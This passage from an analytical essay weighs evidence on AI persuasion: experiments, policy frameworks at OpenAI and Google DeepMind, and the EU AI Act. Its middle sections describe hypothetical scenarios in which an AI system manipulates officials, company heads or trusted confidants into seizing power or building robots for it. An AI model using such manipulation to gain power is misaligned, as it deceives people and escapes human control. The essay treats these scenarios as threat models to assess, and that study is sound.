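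Believers reply that our defences evolved against other humans. The length of a friend's careful 600-word answer suggests effort and concern, but a chatbot can write one almost effortlessly. Human liars hesitate, contradict themselves and risk their reputations. In the contest against experts, listeners could barely tell which persuaders made false claims, so those defences seem to work badly against a fast, fluent stranger.

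Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of counterarguments. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner. But the AI systems' effects did not fade faster than those of the human persuaders.

A determined refusal may also be less protective than it feels. Someone who is sure that no words can influence him has no reason to end the conversation, so a clever persuader might encourage that confidence instead of arguing with it. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the persuader would succeed if the conversation continued.

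Sceptics also argue that people often give in because of what the persuader can offer or withhold. A son sends his mother flowers partly because she would be hurt if he didn't, and he will see her at Christmas. If a chatbot scolds him, he can close the laptop. This looks like a handicap for an AI system that nobody knows, but it is less of one for a system that somebody relies on every day for company, advice or their job.

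### Would slightly better be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* leaves aside the upper limit of AI persuasion and argues that if Lenin and Napoleon could take over countries, a superintelligent AI could choose suitable people and help them do the same. Alternatively, it could focus on a few powerful people. The essay considers the heads of AI companies the most obvious targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and their models write code that runs almost everywhere.

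One reader imagined a less dramatic scenario in which a likeable AI becomes the shared confidant of talented people who are unhappy with the way things are. It gets five of them to trust one another, and they begin to do difficult things on its behalf. The AI holds the group together but doesn't have to be a mastermind.

The friend whose objections prompted the essay thought that the world would push back. An operating system can be secure one minute and compromised the next, but people notice strange events, talk to each other and adapt. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an AI system approaches 50 officials and has a 2% chance with each. The chance that at least one gives in is

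1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

But if each official also has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. More attempts make both a success and a report more likely, so the result depends on whether anybody acts on the reports.

In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video meeting where every other participant was an AI-generated fake, and the firm lost $25 million before anyone noticed the fraud. The employee believed he was following instructions from real colleagues, so the criminals did not need superhuman persuasion. Cases like this support the claim that deceiving one person with the right authority can be enough, though stealing from a company is much easier than governing a country.

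An AI adviser could also have power without being especially persuasive. If a minister's software summarises every report and is nearly always right, the minister may stop reading the originals after a year. What the software leaves out would then shape many decisions. This is dependence more than persuasion, and experiments in which strangers argue for 14 minutes can't measure it.

The 2026 experiments support the premise of this third position better than its conclusion. AI systems are already somewhat better than experts in text, but their lead after several months was only 1.5 points, and no one has tested them on people with power. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness. A mass persuader would then gain more from cheap access to millions of people than from better arguments. Platforms and governments already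 have that access, but an AI system acting alone would have to get it.

Hackenburg and colleagues are more worried about the companies that supply the models. Even if every campaign had the same AI system, its maker could decide which positions it would argue for. But cheap, skilful advocacy might also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

Another objection is that an AI system that couldn't run factories and power stations by itself would still need people after winning them over. Defenders of the third position answer that it would persuade people that AI was safe and get them to build the robots it needed. That is possible, but another long, visible campaign would then have to succeed.

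### What developers and lawmakers have decided

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the most serious risks from its models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In the December 2023 beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the highest of four risk levels for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to mind control as defined here. OpenAI rated models such as GPT-4o and o1 at the second level, "medium".

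OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks the company planned to research. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable because manipulation is vaguer than weapons-making and hard to test before release.

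OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" among four kinds of systemic risk and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. The company has defined three tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

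Monitoring a model after release is a reasonable way to catch a propaganda campaign, which leaves traces across many accounts, but a poor way to discover that the model is far more persuasive than the last, since the company would find out only once people were using it. The argument that testing is difficult is also weaker now that Hackenburg and colleagues have shown how to do it with a few thousand volunteers.

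In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

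OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company cuts models off from the internet during training and monitors them when employees use them for practical work. Cutting off internet access would not stop a model from persuading an employee, so monitoring matters more against that danger.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached it. The threshold is far below mind control, and applying it requires deciding what counts as "substantially".

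The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries backed, takes a middle position, concluding that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs at least as well as human-written content in experiments, and that people already use AI to manipulate others, though not yet widely. It came out in February, before most of the results from the contest against experts.

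Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit people because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

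The main ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended this. Image changes too faint to notice, like those that shifted people's choices by a few points in the laboratory, might count as subliminal, but a company that used them to sell slightly more biscuits would probably escape the ban because the harm would be so small.

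It is also difficult to prove that a particular person would have decided differently. A randomised trial can show that a chatbot changed the decisions of 5% of its users without showing which 5%. A regulator with access to the company's experiments could make a strong case about a group of users, but a single user with a chat log would find it much harder to prove that the chatbot changed their decision.

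### Results that should change minds

Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if an AI system began to clearly beat champion debaters while arguing no faster and at no greater length than a human. That would be a gain in skill, which the present lead does not seem to be. They would also have reason to reconsider if AI caused large changes of opinion that lasted for months on subjects people care deeply about, especially among listeners who knew what the system was trying to do.

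Researchers could also test resistance directly without hurting anyone. They could give each volunteer £50, which the volunteer would lose by pressing a button, then have an AI system spend an hour trying to get them to press it without offering anything in return. If most volunteers pressed the button, but only a few did so when human experts had the same hour, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical case. Unlike Yudkowsky's game, this experiment could have hundreds of players and published transcripts.

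Believers should lower their estimates if a company trained a model directly on millions of measured changes of opinion and it still did little more than list facts faster. The same applies if the effects of daily conversations levelled off after a week or two as listeners became wary. Believers can reasonably say that nobody has published either experiment yet.

The most informative evidence on the third position would come from outside the laboratory. A finding that an AI system had steered officials or executives over months without anyone noticing would strongly support it. The position would be weakened if campaigns and governments used persuasive AI at full scale through several elections and still found only the small effects that political advertising has always had.
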